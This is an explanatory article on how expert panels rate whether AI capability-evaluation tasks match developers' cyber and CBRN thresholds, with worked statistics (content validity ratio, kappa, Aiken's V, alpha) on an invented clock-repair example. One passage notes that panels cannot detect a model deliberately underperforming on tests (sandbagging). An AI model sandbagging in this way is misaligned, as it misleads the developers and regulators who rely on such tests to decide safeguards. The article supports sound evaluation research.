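# Expert Panels That Judge Whether AI Evaluation Tasks Match Capability Thresholds

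## What the judges are asked, and why thresholds need them

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which an AI developer or a regulator requires stronger safeguards for a model. The thresholds that get the most attention concern misuse, such as using a model to help build a biological weapon or break into well-defended computer systems. Developers and government institutes test whether a new model has reached a threshold by giving it tasks, such as answering questions about laboratory work or attacking a practice network. The model's score can't show whether those tasks represent the threshold, so someone who knows the field has to read both the tasks and the threshold and judge how well they match.

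A developer can ask a panel to make that judgment. The members are subject-matter experts, people with training and practice in a field (virologists or penetration testers, for example, rather than specialists in AI or in testing). Working alone, each member compares the tasks with a level description, which is a written account of what a system or person at a given level can do. The organisers then combine the ratings and check how far they agree. School testing has long worked this way. A rating of how well a task matches a level description is called an alignment rating, and an expert who gives such ratings is an alignment judge. "Alignment" in these terms does not refer to whether an AI system shares human values.

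### The thresholds as written

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model at the High level needs strong safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level needs them while the company is still developing it. The equivalent in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is a list of Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. These are the levels for cyberattacks and for biological and similar weapons (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear):

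| Threshold | Core of the wording | Compared with what |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cyber, High | The model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Not stated |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | With no human involved, the model develops "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many hardened critical systems, or it plans and carries out novel attacks given only a broad goal | Not stated |
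| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale" | A baseline without generative AI |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, High | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Uplift to "low to medium resourced actors" that results in additional expected harm at severe scale | A baseline without generative AI |

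A zero-day exploit is an attack on a software flaw that the maker does not yet know about. Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI model than with other available tools. The last column matters because of uplift. If a person could have done a task in an afternoon with a 2021 search engine, a model that solves it has shown no uplift in the sense OpenAI uses for biology, even if its answer looks impressive.

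Developers keep revising these texts. OpenAI's wording dates from April 2025, and the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the whole document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's post *Path to Astra* still used the existing framework, placing the company's model Astra at the Critical cyber level. Google DeepMind's wording comes from version 3.1, of April 2026, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, still includes assessments against critical capability levels. By contrast, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had deferred a decision on a cyber threshold and then dropped the category altogether in the February 2026 version of its policy. An alignment judge using that version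 would have had no threshold to compare a cyber task with.

### From the wording to a set of tasks

Anterola and colleagues also draw a distinction that changes the judge's job. OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what a model can do. Google DeepMind's describes a result in the world, additional harm at severe scale, so the same model could meet OpenAI's High level without triggering Google DeepMind's. With the OpenAI wording, an expert can at least hold the task and the described ability side by side. With the Google DeepMind wording there is a missing step in between. Anterola and colleagues write the expected harm from one type of attack as

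expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm from each success. A solved hacking task is mainly evidence about P. It reveals very little about N, which depends on who gets access to the model and what they want to do with it, and a penetration tester has no special insight into that. The practical answer is to write out scenarios first and compare the tasks with the scenarios. Google DeepMind builds its tests around threats and risk scenarios from its own threat modelling, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends scenarios that specify the attacker, the stages of the attack and the bottlenecks where a model's help would count most.

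Even the ability wording doesn't specify how hardened a "reasonably hardened" system is, or how many systems count as "many". This vagueness is common. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria and found that thresholds often rest on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition behind them. No developer reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The study scored published documents, and a company may well have sharper definitions in-house, but an outside expert on a panel has only the wording the organisers provide.

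OpenAI has since come closer to a proper level description in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, released in May 2026 to meet Californian and European legal requirements. The framework sets three tiers for each of several risks, with a description and examples for each tier. The upper two cyber tiers repeat High and Critical nearly word for word, though Tier 2 now specifies uplift to "small organizations", which the older High level did not mention. The examples help, but they also show how fine the distinctions are. In the CBRN table, a Tier 1 model "troubleshoots common failure modes without prompting", while a Tier 2 model supplies information that "enables accurate and successful troubleshooting". An expert judging a troubleshooting task has to decide which of those it calls for, and two competent people could easily disagree.

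### Relevance, level and coverage

An organiser can ask a judge whether a task is relevant to the threshold, which level it demands, and whether the whole set of tasks covers the threshold. A harmless invented case shows why these three questions should not be merged into one about whether the tasks are good.

Suppose a model meets the threshold if it gives a person with basic workshop skills enough help, beyond what repair manuals offer, to get a broken pendulum clock running again. Three levels describe what a model can do. At Level 1, it repeats the general advice in a beginner's manual. At Level 2, which is the threshold, it works out what is wrong with a particular clock from its owner's description and guides the whole repair. At Level 3, it designs replacement parts for which no pattern survives. One evaluation task might be: "A pendulum clock stops ten minutes after winding. Name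 the most likely causes and explain how to check for each."

The task is relevant, since nobody can repair a clock without finding out why it stops. But any beginner's book has that list, so the task only requires Level 1, and the threshold is at Level 2. Coverage is a question about the whole set, so judges can't assess it from one task. Suppose the developer writes forty questions of this kind and makes them harder until the judges place every one at Level 2. All forty are then relevant and at the right level, but they cover diagnosis and leave out most of the repair, including letting down the mainspring safely before opening the movement, dealing with worn pivot holes, and getting the wheels back between the plates.

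How much each answer matters depends on what the developer wants to conclude. Failing a task is good evidence that a model is below the threshold only if any system at the threshold would have to manage that task. The judges must therefore rate the task as essential, not merely related, and its level must be no higher than the threshold's. The content validity ratio, a score for a single task, is based on those "essential" votes. If a model passes every task, coverage matters more, because the developer is inferring the whole ability from a sample of it. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that some tests can help rule a threshold out, but that passing them does not establish that a model has reached it. The company says it has therefore treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*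 (2026), it reported such a doubt about Astra, based on test results and expert assessments together.

### Grading answers and setting the pass mark

Alignment judges rate the tasks, and they can finish before any model has seen one. Grading is a separate job that comes later, when somebody reads a model's answer and decides whether it is right. A third job is setting the pass mark, the score at which the developer will treat the threshold as possibly reached, perhaps 30 out of 40. OpenAI fixes such performance levels in advance. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its Critical Capability Levels, so that a warning comes before the next full assessment is due. Experts may contribute to all three jobs, and some of the same people may do them, but a panel that has rated forty tasks as relevant and at Level 2 has not judged whether 30 correct answers is enough.

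Each job can go wrong while the others go right. A task can have a correct answer key and still be at the wrong level, or get good alignment ratings and still be scored incorrectly. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites a study of ten popular tests for AI agents (systems that act through software over many steps). In one test, agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks. An expert reading those tasks on paper might reasonably have called them relevant and placed them at a sensible level. To find the fault, someone has to run the task, or at least read the scoring rule along with the question. The same study found flaws in the tasks themselves in seven of the ten tests, and flaws in the scoring in seven.

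### Content validity

Alignment ratings help to establish what testing specialists call content validity, the degree to which a set of tasks represents the ability that its makers want to measure. Content validity is one part of validity as a whole, which the American professional standards for testing define as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of test scores for a particular use. A test is therefore not valid or invalid in itself, because the same scores can support one claim and fail to support another. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a model that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The claim that the model can also solve textbook linear algebra goes only slightly beyond that evidence, but the claim that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert goes much further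 and so needs more evidence.

They list four forms of validity besides content validity. Criterion validity is whether scores correlate with a trusted outside measure, including later real-world results. Construct validity is whether the test measures the intended ability and nothing else. External validity is whether the results hold in other settings, and consequential validity concerns the effects of using the test.

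Most tests can be validated largely by comparing scores with later outcomes, which is called criterion validity. A driving examiner, for example, can look up who later had accidents. This check is mostly unavailable for the thresholds in the table above, because they exist to prevent the outcome in question. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks a danger only if the harm is "net new", meaning that nobody can currently bring it about in the same way without advanced AI, so there is no record of past cases to compare scores with. Researchers can run harmless stand-ins, such as a trial in which novices attempt safe laboratory work with and without a model, and these give better evidence of uplift than a quiz. But somebody then has to judge whether the safe work resembles the dangerous work closely enough, which is the alignment question again. The strongest reason why thresholds need judges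 seems to be that their tests must rely more on content validity, because other evidence is scarce.

The panel's judgment alone cannot show whether a model has reached a threshold. A panel that looks only at the tasks would not detect that a model had seen the questions in training or was deliberately underperforming on the test, which OpenAI lists as sandbagging.

### False alarms and false reassurance

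If the tasks are too easy, a model passes them and the developer raises a false alarm, declaring a threshold reached when the model offers no more help than a manual would. Omitting a needed ability from the tasks can lead to an error in either direction, depending on how the threshold is structured. If an attacker must complete every one of several steps (risk modellers call this an AND gate), leaving a step out of the tests tends to produce a false alarm, because the model does well on the tested steps but would have got stuck on the untested one.

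Where any one of several routes is enough to meet a threshold (an OR gate), leaving one out of the task set produces false reassurance. Both of OpenAI's cyber thresholds join alternatives with "or". A set of only full attacks on practice networks could clear a model that fails at those but is good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and that alone is enough for High. The same mistake can happen with uplift. If novices can manage all but one step using existing manuals, a model that helps with that step may be all they need, even if it does poorly on the others. A task set without that step would miss the model's effect.

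Caban cites an analysis that sorted 194,955 questions from public tests by the capabilities relevant to the EU's AI Act. Questions about models making things up accounted for 61.6% of the relevant coverage, while no questions covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. The analysis left out the private tests that developers use for their own thresholds, so it cannot show whether those have the same gaps. But it shows that tests designed for other purposes can omit dangerous capabilities that a regulator wants to assess. Salaudeen and colleagues warn of "a false sense of security" because the AI Act refers to benchmarks as one indicator for deciding which models carry systemic risk.

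A false alarm at OpenAI's Critical level could stop a major project unnecessarily, because the company's rule is to halt further development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards. False reassurance could lead a developer to release a model without the safeguards its abilities call for, in areas where OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people. A developer can lower the pass mark to reduce false reassurances, at the risk of more false alarms. This works only for abilities that the tasks test. Lowering the pass mark on forty questions about diagnosing clocks would not show whether the model can help someone reassemble one.

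## The content validity ratio and measures of agreement, worked on an example

After the panel has rated the tasks, the content validity ratio (CVR) helps the organiser decide which ones to keep. It turns the votes on one task into a number between -1 and +1. To find out whether the judges read the level descriptions in the same way, the organiser needs a different statistic, such as kappa, which compares their ratings across many tasks. People often call both statistics measures of agreement, which causes a lot of confusion.

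### Lawshe's procedure

Charles Lawshe, an American industrial psychologist, published the content validity ratio (CVR) in 1975 for employers who had to show that their hiring tests matched the job. Civil rights law and a few court cases had put such tests under scrutiny. *Recalculation of the Critical Values for Lawshe's Content Validity Ratio* (Wilson, Pan and Schumsky, 2012) reports that Lawshe feared the courts would decide what counted as good evidence if psychologists didn't agree on it first.

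Each judge puts every task into one of three categories: "essential", "useful, but not essential" or "not necessary". The organiser counts the "essential" votes and calculates

CVR = (n_e - N/2) / (N/2)

where n_e is the number of judges who voted "essential" and N is the size of the panel. The result is +1 if every judge calls the task essential, 0 if half of them do, and -1 if none do. This is just the share of "essential" votes on a different scale: a share s gives a CVR of 2s - 1. Lawshe thought the conversion worthwhile because a reader can see from the sign whether a task had a majority.

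Suppose ten clock repairers rate five tasks for the invented clock-repair threshold. The last column shows how often ten coin tosses would produce at least that many heads.

| Task | "Essential" votes | CVR | Probability by coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. List the likely causes when a clock stops ten minutes after winding, and how to check for each | 10 | 1.0 | 0.001 |
| B. Explain how to let down the mainspring safely | 9 | 0.8 | 0.011 |
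| C. Decide from a description whether a worn pivot hole needs repair | 8 | 0.6 | 0.055 |
| D. Explain how to adjust the pendulum so that the clock keeps good time | 5 | 0 | 0.623 |
| E. Estimate the clock's age from its dial | 2 | -0.6 | 0.989 |

The formula treats "useful" and "not necessary" ratings the same, so Task D would have a CVR of 0 whichever of these ratings the other five judges gave it.

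### How many votes are enough

If ten panelists voted by tossing coins, an item would get a majority of six or more votes 38% of the time. Lawshe therefore included a table of minimum CVRs for panels of different sizes, which his colleague Lowell Schipper had calculated.

Such a table is calculated by supposing that the judges have no real view of a task and each votes "essential" with probability one half. Ten judges can then vote in 2^10 = 1,024 equally likely ways. All ten vote "essential" in one of these and exactly nine do in ten of them, so the probability of nine or more votes is 11/1,024, or 1.1%. Exactly eight do in another 45, which brings the probability of eight or more to 56/1,024, or 5.5%. The test is one-sided, because only a surplus of "essential" votes counts in a task's favour. The usual convention allows a 5% risk of accepting a task by luck, so a task needs nine votes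 from ten judges. Tasks A and B pass, and Task C misses by half a percentage point.

With five judges, all five must agree. The probability that all five agree by luck is 1/32, or 3.1%, while the probability that at least four do is 19%. Panels of six and seven must also be unanimous. A panel of four cannot pass any task, because even a unanimous vote would come up by luck one time in 16, or 6.25%. This matters for capability thresholds because in some fields an organiser may struggle to find four people who are qualified and allowed to see the tasks.

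### The argument over Lawshe's table

Lawshe never explained how Schipper had calculated the values, and both men had died by the time Wilson and colleagues tried to reconstruct the method. The table also appeared to contain a misprint, because the minimum CVR generally falls as panels get bigger but rises from 0.75 for eight judges to 0.78 for nine. Wilson and colleagues failed to reproduce the values exactly. They concluded that Lawshe had probably labelled a two-sided test as one-sided and published a replacement table.

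Most of the errors were in the replacement. Ayre and Scally (2014), in *Critical values for Lawshe's content validity ratio*, reproduced Schipper's values by using exact probabilities for panels below ten and a bell-curve approximation for larger ones. The suspicious rise between eight and nine judges is real, and it occurs because votes are whole numbers. Seven or more votes out of eight would happen by chance 3.5% of the time, which is rare enough. Seven or more out of nine would happen 9% of the time, so nine judges need eight votes, which is a higher proportion than seven out of eight.

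The only error they found in Lawshe's table is at 13 judges, where it gives a minimum CVR of 0.54. Ten votes are enough for a panel of that size, but they give a CVR of 0.538. An organiser who compares the CVR with the table could reject a task that had passed, so it's safer to count votes.

Wilson and colleagues had misread the output of a spreadsheet function. For 15 judges it returns 11, meaning that a panel of coin-tossers would cast 11 or fewer "essential" votes at least 95% of the time. The panel therefore needs 12 votes, but Wilson and colleagues took the answer to be 11. They also left out the continuity correction, a half-vote adjustment that statisticians make when they use a smooth curve to approximate whole numbers. For ten judges the two versions of the approximation are

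without the correction: 1.645 / √10 = 0.52

with the correction: (1.645 × √10 + 1) / 10 = 0.62

where 1.645 is the point on the bell curve that leaves 5% above it. Task C has a CVR of 0.6, so it passes under the lower minimum and fails under the higher one. The exact calculation also rejects it.

The same arithmetic suggests how the idea of a mislabelled test arose. A two-sided test without the correction gives 1.96 / √10, which is also 0.62, so at ten judges it looks as though Schipper had used one. At 40 judges, the two-sided test gives 0.31, but Lawshe's table has 0.29. Ayre and Scally advise against using the 2012 table. That seems right, and readers of any study that used it should check whether tasks were accepted with one vote too few.

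### What counts as chance

The judges have three answers to choose from, so somebody picking at random would say "essential" a third of the time, not half. Wilson and colleagues regarded one third as the conventional choice but found that it fitted Lawshe's table badly, since Lawshe had merged the two lower categories. Ayre and Scally also used one half, while acknowledging that there are three possible answers. The exact binomial calculation gives these requirements under each assumption:

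| Judges | Votes needed if chance is 1/2 | Lowest passing CVR | Votes needed if chance is 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Cannot pass | None | 3 |
| 4 | Cannot pass | None | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 1.00 | 5 |
| 7 | 7 | 1.00 | 5 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.75 | 6 |
| 9 | 8 | 0.78 | 6 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.80 | 7 |
| 11 | 9 | 0.64 | 7 |
| 15 | 12 | 0.60 | 9 |
| 20 | 15 | 0.50 | 11 |

With a chance value of one third, three judges are enough, and Task C passes comfortably. The rule that four judges are too few therefore depends on the assumed chance value.

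There is still a good reason to prefer one half. With that value, an organiser tests whether the votes are good evidence that *most* experts of this kind would call the task essential. With one third, the organiser would only be testing whether more than a third of them would, and few people would defend including a task on that basis. A model of random picking isn't very interesting under either value, because experts who take the job seriously don't pick answers at random.

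If judges tend to say yes, the usual minimum becomes too lenient. Suppose each clock repairer calls 70% of tasks essential regardless of their content, perhaps because somebody had plainly worked hard on them. An arbitrary task then gets nine or more votes 15% of the time instead of 1%. An organiser can detect this tendency by including a few tasks that don't belong. Task E, about the clock's age, is one such task in the example, and it got only two votes, which suggests that these judges aren't calling everything essential.

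All these calculations also assume that the judges vote independently. If the ten repairers come from two workshops, and those in each workshop discuss the tasks before voting, the organiser has closer to two independent opinions than ten.

*A review of Lawshe's method for calculating content validity* (2023) compares several methods that allow smaller panels. One is a chi-squared test that can accept a task on the votes of four unanimous judges because it allows a 10% risk of error instead of 5%, a change the review notes its inventor did not justify. The review prefers a Bayesian method from Baghestani and colleagues, after correcting a calculation error in the original. This method first treats every level of support among experts, from 0% to 100%, as equally likely, then updates on the votes. It accepts a task if the probability that support is 50% or less has fallen below 5%. After four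 votes out of four that probability is 1/32, or 3.1%, so the task passes, as does Task C at 3.3%.

The evidence is the same four unanimous votes under every method, and whether they are enough depends on how much the organiser is willing to assume beforehand. The organiser could reasonably choose the Bayesian rule for a small panel, provided they do so before seeing the ratings. Choosing it afterwards because Task C had narrowly missed the minimum would defeat the purpose of having one.

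### Why good tasks fail

A minimum CVR protects against accepting a task by luck, but it protects much less against rejecting a task that most experts would support. Suppose 80% of all qualified clock repairers think a task is essential. A random panel of ten needs nine votes to accept the task, and will do so only 38% of the time. A panel of eleven also needs nine votes, and will accept it 62% of the time. A panel of 20 will accept it 80% of the time.

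Ayre and Scally call panel sizes like 11 "preferred" because adding one judge to reach them lowers the required proportion of votes a lot. Going from 12 judges to 13 also lowers it, since both sizes need ten votes, but going from 13 to 14 raises it. An organiser who has ten judges should probably try hard to find one more.

This is in tension with a common recommendation, made in 1986, that more than ten judges are probably unnecessary. Milano, Ponticorvo and Marocco (2025) cited it in *Comparing Human Expertise and Large Language Models Embeddings in Content Validity Assessment* and used ten judges. The judges were psychology graduate students, whose ratings of personality questionnaire items served as a baseline for comparison with language models. The CVR formula doesn't take judges' qualifications into account, so ten students would produce the same CVR as ten professors who voted identically.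 The organiser has to establish separately whether the judges are qualified.

Finding judges is hard even in ordinary fields. For a study of teaching skills in Chile, included in the 2023 review, the researchers identified 14 suitable evaluators, and eight agreed to take part.

Wilson and colleagues thought it was safer to err toward a strict minimum for hiring tests, because this protects an employer from the accusation that the test includes things nobody needs for the job. The balance is different for capability thresholds, because the developer may miss evidence of a dangerous ability if the panel rejects Task C and a model would have solved it. A rejected task with a positive CVR is worth reviewing, for example by asking the judges who voted against it why they did so. Two clock repairers may have found the wording unclear, which is easy to fix.

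### The content validity index

The content validity index (CVI) summarises a whole set of tasks, but researchers use the name for several calculations. Lawshe's version is the average CVR of the tasks that passed, which for the clock panel is the average of 1.0 and 0.8, or 0.90. The average over all five tasks is 0.36. With ten judges, no task can pass with a CVR below 0.8, so Lawshe's index can't fall below 0.8 either, however many tasks the panel rejected.

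Averaging over every task avoids that problem but can let through tasks that fall short individually. In the Chilean study, 56 of 71 items had a CVR above 0.71, and the average for all items was 0.77. The researchers compared that average with a published minimum of 0.7 and kept every item, including the 15 that had not exceeded 0.71. Other authors have proposed minimums of 0.5 and 0.8 for the same index, so the choice of minimum can easily determine the result.

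Nursing researchers use another version, in which judges rate how *relevant* each item is, normally on a four-point scale. An item's index is the share of judges who choose one of the top two points. *The content validity index* (2006) reports that researchers calculate this index consistently but combine the items' indexes in two ways. Some average them, while others calculate the proportion of items that every judge rated as relevant, and published studies don't always make clear which method was used.

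The two methods can give very different results. Suppose that 10, 10, 9, 9 and 6 of the ten clock repairers rate the five tasks as relevant. The average proportion is 0.88, but the method that requires unanimity gives 0.40, because all ten agree on only two of the five tasks. Unanimity is also harder to reach on a larger panel, because each extra judge might disagree.

Relevance is also an easier standard to meet than being essential. Nine of the ten repairers consider Task D, the pendulum task, relevant to repairing a clock, but only five consider it essential. So a relevance index of 0.9 wouldn't let a developer treat failure on Task D as evidence that a model is below the threshold. The scales are also easy to mix up, since a minimum of 0.7 means seven votes out of ten as a share of judges but nine as a CVR.

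### Aiken's V

The psychologist Lewis Aiken proposed an index that keeps the strength of each rating instead of sorting the answers into yes and no. If judges rate a task from 1 to 5, his V is

V = (average rating - 1) / (5 - 1)

so it runs from 0, when everyone gives the lowest rating, to 1, when everyone gives the highest. Ten judges of whom five choose 5 and five choose 4 have an average of 4.5 and a V of 0.875. Aiken also published tables for deciding whether a value is higher than chance would produce, and these treat every point on the scale as equally likely. That assumption is open to the same objection as the coin toss, since real judges rarely use the whole scale evenly.

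V suits questions whose answers are a matter of degree, such as how closely a practice network resembles a real company's. But like any average, it can conceal disagreement. V is 0.70 when eight judges rate a task 4 and two rate it 3. It is also 0.70 when seven rate it 5 and three rate it 1, even though three experts then think the task is useless. The organiser therefore needs to see the spread of ratings as well as the average.

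Large AI benchmarks often report plain averages, which have the same limitation. For *L2-Bench*, Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) asked 221 practitioners in 45 countries to rate material for a test of how well AI models support language teaching. Ratings averaged 4.42 out of 5 for task authenticity and 4.18 for the adequacy of the scoring criteria. If the scale started at 1, those are V values of 0.86 and 0.80. These averages suggest that practitioners broadly approved of the material, but most raters could still have considered some tasks artificial.

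A more elaborate approach fits a statistical model to the ratings. Kreitchmann, Nájera and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing content validity assessment with Item Response Theory modeling*, applied to experts' ratings a family of models normally used to analyze test-takers' answers. They then tested how well the results predicted factor loadings, which are calculated from people's answers and measure how strongly each item reflects the intended trait. The model explained 11% to 17% more of the variation in loadings than the traditional indices did. That is a worthwhile gain, and most studies of expert ratings lack such an outside check. A panel of five judging 40 restricted tasks may well have too little data for such a model to help.

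### Two judges and twenty tasks

So far the organiser has looked at tasks one at a time. To see whether judges apply the level descriptions the same way, he or she has to compare their ratings over a whole set. Suppose two clock repairers, working alone, each sort 20 tasks into below, at and above the threshold.

| | Judge 2: below | Judge 2: at | Judge 2: above | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1: below | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
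| Judge 1: at | 1 | 12 | 1 | 14 |
| Judge 1: above | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 3 | 15 | 2 | 20 |

The two judges chose the same level for 2 + 12 + 1 = 15 tasks, so their agreement is 0.75. *A Comparison of Consensus, Consistency, and Measurement Approaches to Estimating Interrater Reliability* (Stemler, 2004) gives 70% as a typical guideline for this figure, which they meet.

But both of them put most tasks at the threshold, so they would often have matched even if they had assigned the levels without reading the tasks. Judge 1 chose "at" for 14 of the 20 tasks and Judge 2 for 15. If their choices were unrelated, they would both choose it with probability 14/20 × 15/20, or 0.525. The same calculation gives 0.0225 for "below" and 0.015 for "above". The expected agreement is the sum of the three, 0.5625. Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, is the agreement beyond chance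 as a share of the most there could have been:

kappa = (0.75 - 0.5625) / (1 - 0.5625) = 0.43

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. A widely cited scale by Landis and Koch rates values from 0.41 to 0.60 as moderate and higher values as substantial or better. The kappa in this example is uncertain because it is based on so few tasks. Its approximate 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.86, or from chance-level to excellent agreement.

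Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement as equally bad, though confusing "below" with "above" is surely worse than confusing "below" with "at". Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. With linear weights on three levels, two ratings that are one level apart earn half a point. The judges were one level apart on five tasks and never two levels apart, so their weighted agreement is 0.75 + 0.5 × 5/20 = 0.875. Giving the same half credit to near misses in the expected agreement raises it to 0.7625, and

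weighted kappa = (0.875 - 0.7625) / (1 - 0.7625) = 0.47

Squaring the distances instead, which is also common, gives a near miss three quarters of a point and produces a weighted kappa of 0.55. An organiser should therefore choose the weights in advance and report them.

Some studies use no weights and count any two ratings within one level of each other as agreement. By that standard, the two judges agree on all 20 tasks. Stemler warns that this inflates the agreement rate on short scales, where nearly every pair of levels is adjacent. The scale in this example has only three levels.

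### When most tasks sit at one level

Developers write tasks to test a threshold, so most of the tasks should be at that threshold, and kappa drops when most ratings fall in one category. Suppose two judges agree that 18 of 20 tasks are at the threshold, and each places a different one of the other two above it. They agree on 90% of the tasks. But because each judge rates 19 tasks as "at", the agreement expected by chance is 90.5%, and kappa is -0.05.

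This effect makes some sense, though Gwet (2021), in *Handbook of Inter-Rater Reliability*, discusses it among kappa's paradoxes. The two judges both favour the answer "at the threshold", but they haven't shown that they could recognise a task that was somewhere else, because whenever one of them thought they saw one, the other disagreed. If the tasks really are all at the threshold, the judges may be doing excellent work, but the ratings contain very little evidence of it.

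An organiser can supply such evidence by adding tasks that are clearly too easy or too hard. Suppose the organiser adds five of each to the earlier set of 20, and both judges place all ten correctly. Agreement rises from 0.75 to 0.83, expected agreement falls to 0.37, and kappa rises from 0.43 to 0.74. On the Landis and Koch scale, agreement has gone from moderate to substantial, even though the judges' ratings of the original 20 tasks haven't changed.

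So extra tasks can show that judges aren't giving the same answer to everything, but an organiser can also use them to make agreement look better than it is on the difficult cases. Stemler, citing Uebersax, says that kappas from different studies can't be meaningfully compared unless the proportions in each category are the same. Publishing the full table of ratings solves most of this problem because readers can then see where the judges disagree. A table like the one above doesn't reveal what the tasks contain, so even a developer that keeps its tasks secret could publish it.

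Gwet's AC1 is an alternative to kappa whose estimate of chance agreement doesn't rise when one category dominates. For the original 20 tasks, AC1 is 0.68 and kappa is 0.43. Reporting either figure is defensible if the organiser says which statistic it is, but calculating both and reporting only the higher one is not.

### More than two judges

With a larger panel, the organiser can calculate kappa for every pair of judges. Stemler recommends reporting the lowest, highest and middle values. This is useful because a judge who has misunderstood the level descriptions will lower the kappa of every pair that includes them. Other versions of kappa measure agreement among several judges at once.

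These become awkward when some ratings are missing. Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff, copes better. It compares the disagreement among the judges with the disagreement expected by chance:

alpha = 1 - (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of judges and can treat levels as unordered, ordered or numerical. For the original 20 tasks, with the levels treated as unordered, alpha is 0.44, almost the same as kappa. Its advantage is that it can still be calculated when some judges haven't rated every task, for instance because security rules allow them to see only part of the set. Gwet's handbook also covers designs with three or more judges in which each task goes to at most two of them.

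If judges give numbers instead of levels, such as the hours a skilled person would need for a task, the intraclass correlation is usually the better choice. It estimates how much of the variation in the ratings comes from real differences between tasks rather than from the judges. It has several versions, and choosing the wrong one can hide a serious problem. Suppose one judge estimates that five tasks would take 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 hours, and another estimates 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. They rank the tasks in the same order, but the second judge's estimates are always two hours higher. The version that measures consistency ignores this gap and gives a perfect 1.0, while the version that measures absolute agreement counts it and gives 0.56.

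Stemler's main argument is that researchers should say whether they are reporting consensus, meaning that judges give the same rating, or consistency, meaning that their ratings differ in a predictable way. Consistency is enough for ranking students, because an examiner who is always two points harsher affects everyone equally, and the organiser can add the two points back. It isn't enough for a capability threshold. If one judge always places tasks a level higher than another, they disagree about whether each task is at the threshold, which is what the panel was asked to decide. The organiser can't fix this by adding a level to the lower ratings without first deciding which judge is right.

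Training the judges on the level descriptions can bring their ratings closer together, but it can also go too far. Stemler cites a warning that judges under pressure to agree stop being independent, so the agreement figure goes up while the ratings contain less information. The organiser should calculate agreement from the ratings judges gave before discussing them. Agreement also depends on the particular judges, tasks and occasion, so a high figure from last year's panel doesn't show that this year's panel will agree.

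Good agreement lets an organiser save the experts' time. Stemler suggests that two judges who have shown they agree can split the remaining work, with both rating about 30% of it to check that they still agree. If 100 items remained, each judge would rate 35 alone and both would rate the other 30.

### How many judges a panel needs

An organiser can use generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed for educational tests, to estimate from a small trial how many judges a full study needs. A few judges rate the same tasks, and the organiser splits the variation in their ratings into three parts: real differences between tasks, differences in how strict the judges are overall, and a remainder that includes judges' disagreements about particular tasks, carelessness and luck.

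Suppose a trial gives variances of 0.4 for the tasks, 0.1 for overall strictness and 0.5 for the remainder. Only the first is useful information. If the organiser averages the ratings of n judges, the unwanted parts shrink in proportion, and the dependability of the average is

dependability = 0.4 / (0.4 + (0.1 + 0.5) / n)

One judge gives a reliability of 0.40, three give 0.67 and six give 0.80. Reaching 0.90 takes 14 judges, so the last improvement requires eight more, which is more than the six needed to reach 0.80. In this example, most of the variation comes from disagreements about individual tasks, and only a small part comes from differences in how strict the judges are. This suggests that clearer tasks or better level descriptions might improve reliability as much as extra judges would.

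The method could also compare other changes, such as having each judge rate the tasks on two separate days. But its estimates depend on the quality of the trial, and a trial with three judges gives only a very rough idea of how much judges vary. The method also assumes that the panel is a random sample of all suitable judges, and averaging only removes errors that differ from judge to judge. If all 14 people learned the trade from the same teacher and share the same misconception, averaging their ratings will not reduce the error it causes.

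### Agreement, level and coverage

Because the CVR counts only "essential" votes, it can be very low when judges agree. A task that nobody calls essential has a CVR of -1. Ayre and Scally label that end of the scale "perfect disagreement", but the judges agree completely that the task isn't essential. Tasks C and E have eight and two "essential" votes from the ten judges, so their CVRs are 0.6 and -0.6. Yet the level of agreement is the same, since two judges picked at random have a 64% chance of having voted the same way on either task.

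Agreement also doesn't make the judges right. Task A got all ten votes, although it is only at Level 1, since any beginner's manual has the answer. The CVR could not show this because Lawshe's three categories don't measure level. Even if the organiser also asks about level, ten experienced repairers might all wrongly place the task at Level 2 because they have forgotten what a beginner can look up. To discover the mistake, somebody has to check the manual or give the task to a few beginners.

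The CVR also cannot measure coverage, because judges vote only on the tasks they are given. The statistics website Statistics By Jim notes that the CVR separates necessary questions from unnecessary ones but "does not identify missing facets". None of the five clock tasks involves getting the wheels back between the plates, and no pattern of votes on those five could show that this is missing. Applying the nine-vote minimum reduces coverage further by removing Task C, the only task about worn pivot holes. An organiser has to ask about coverage separately, by giving judges the level description and inviting them to name anything that no task tests. It makes sense to ask again after removing the tasks that failed.

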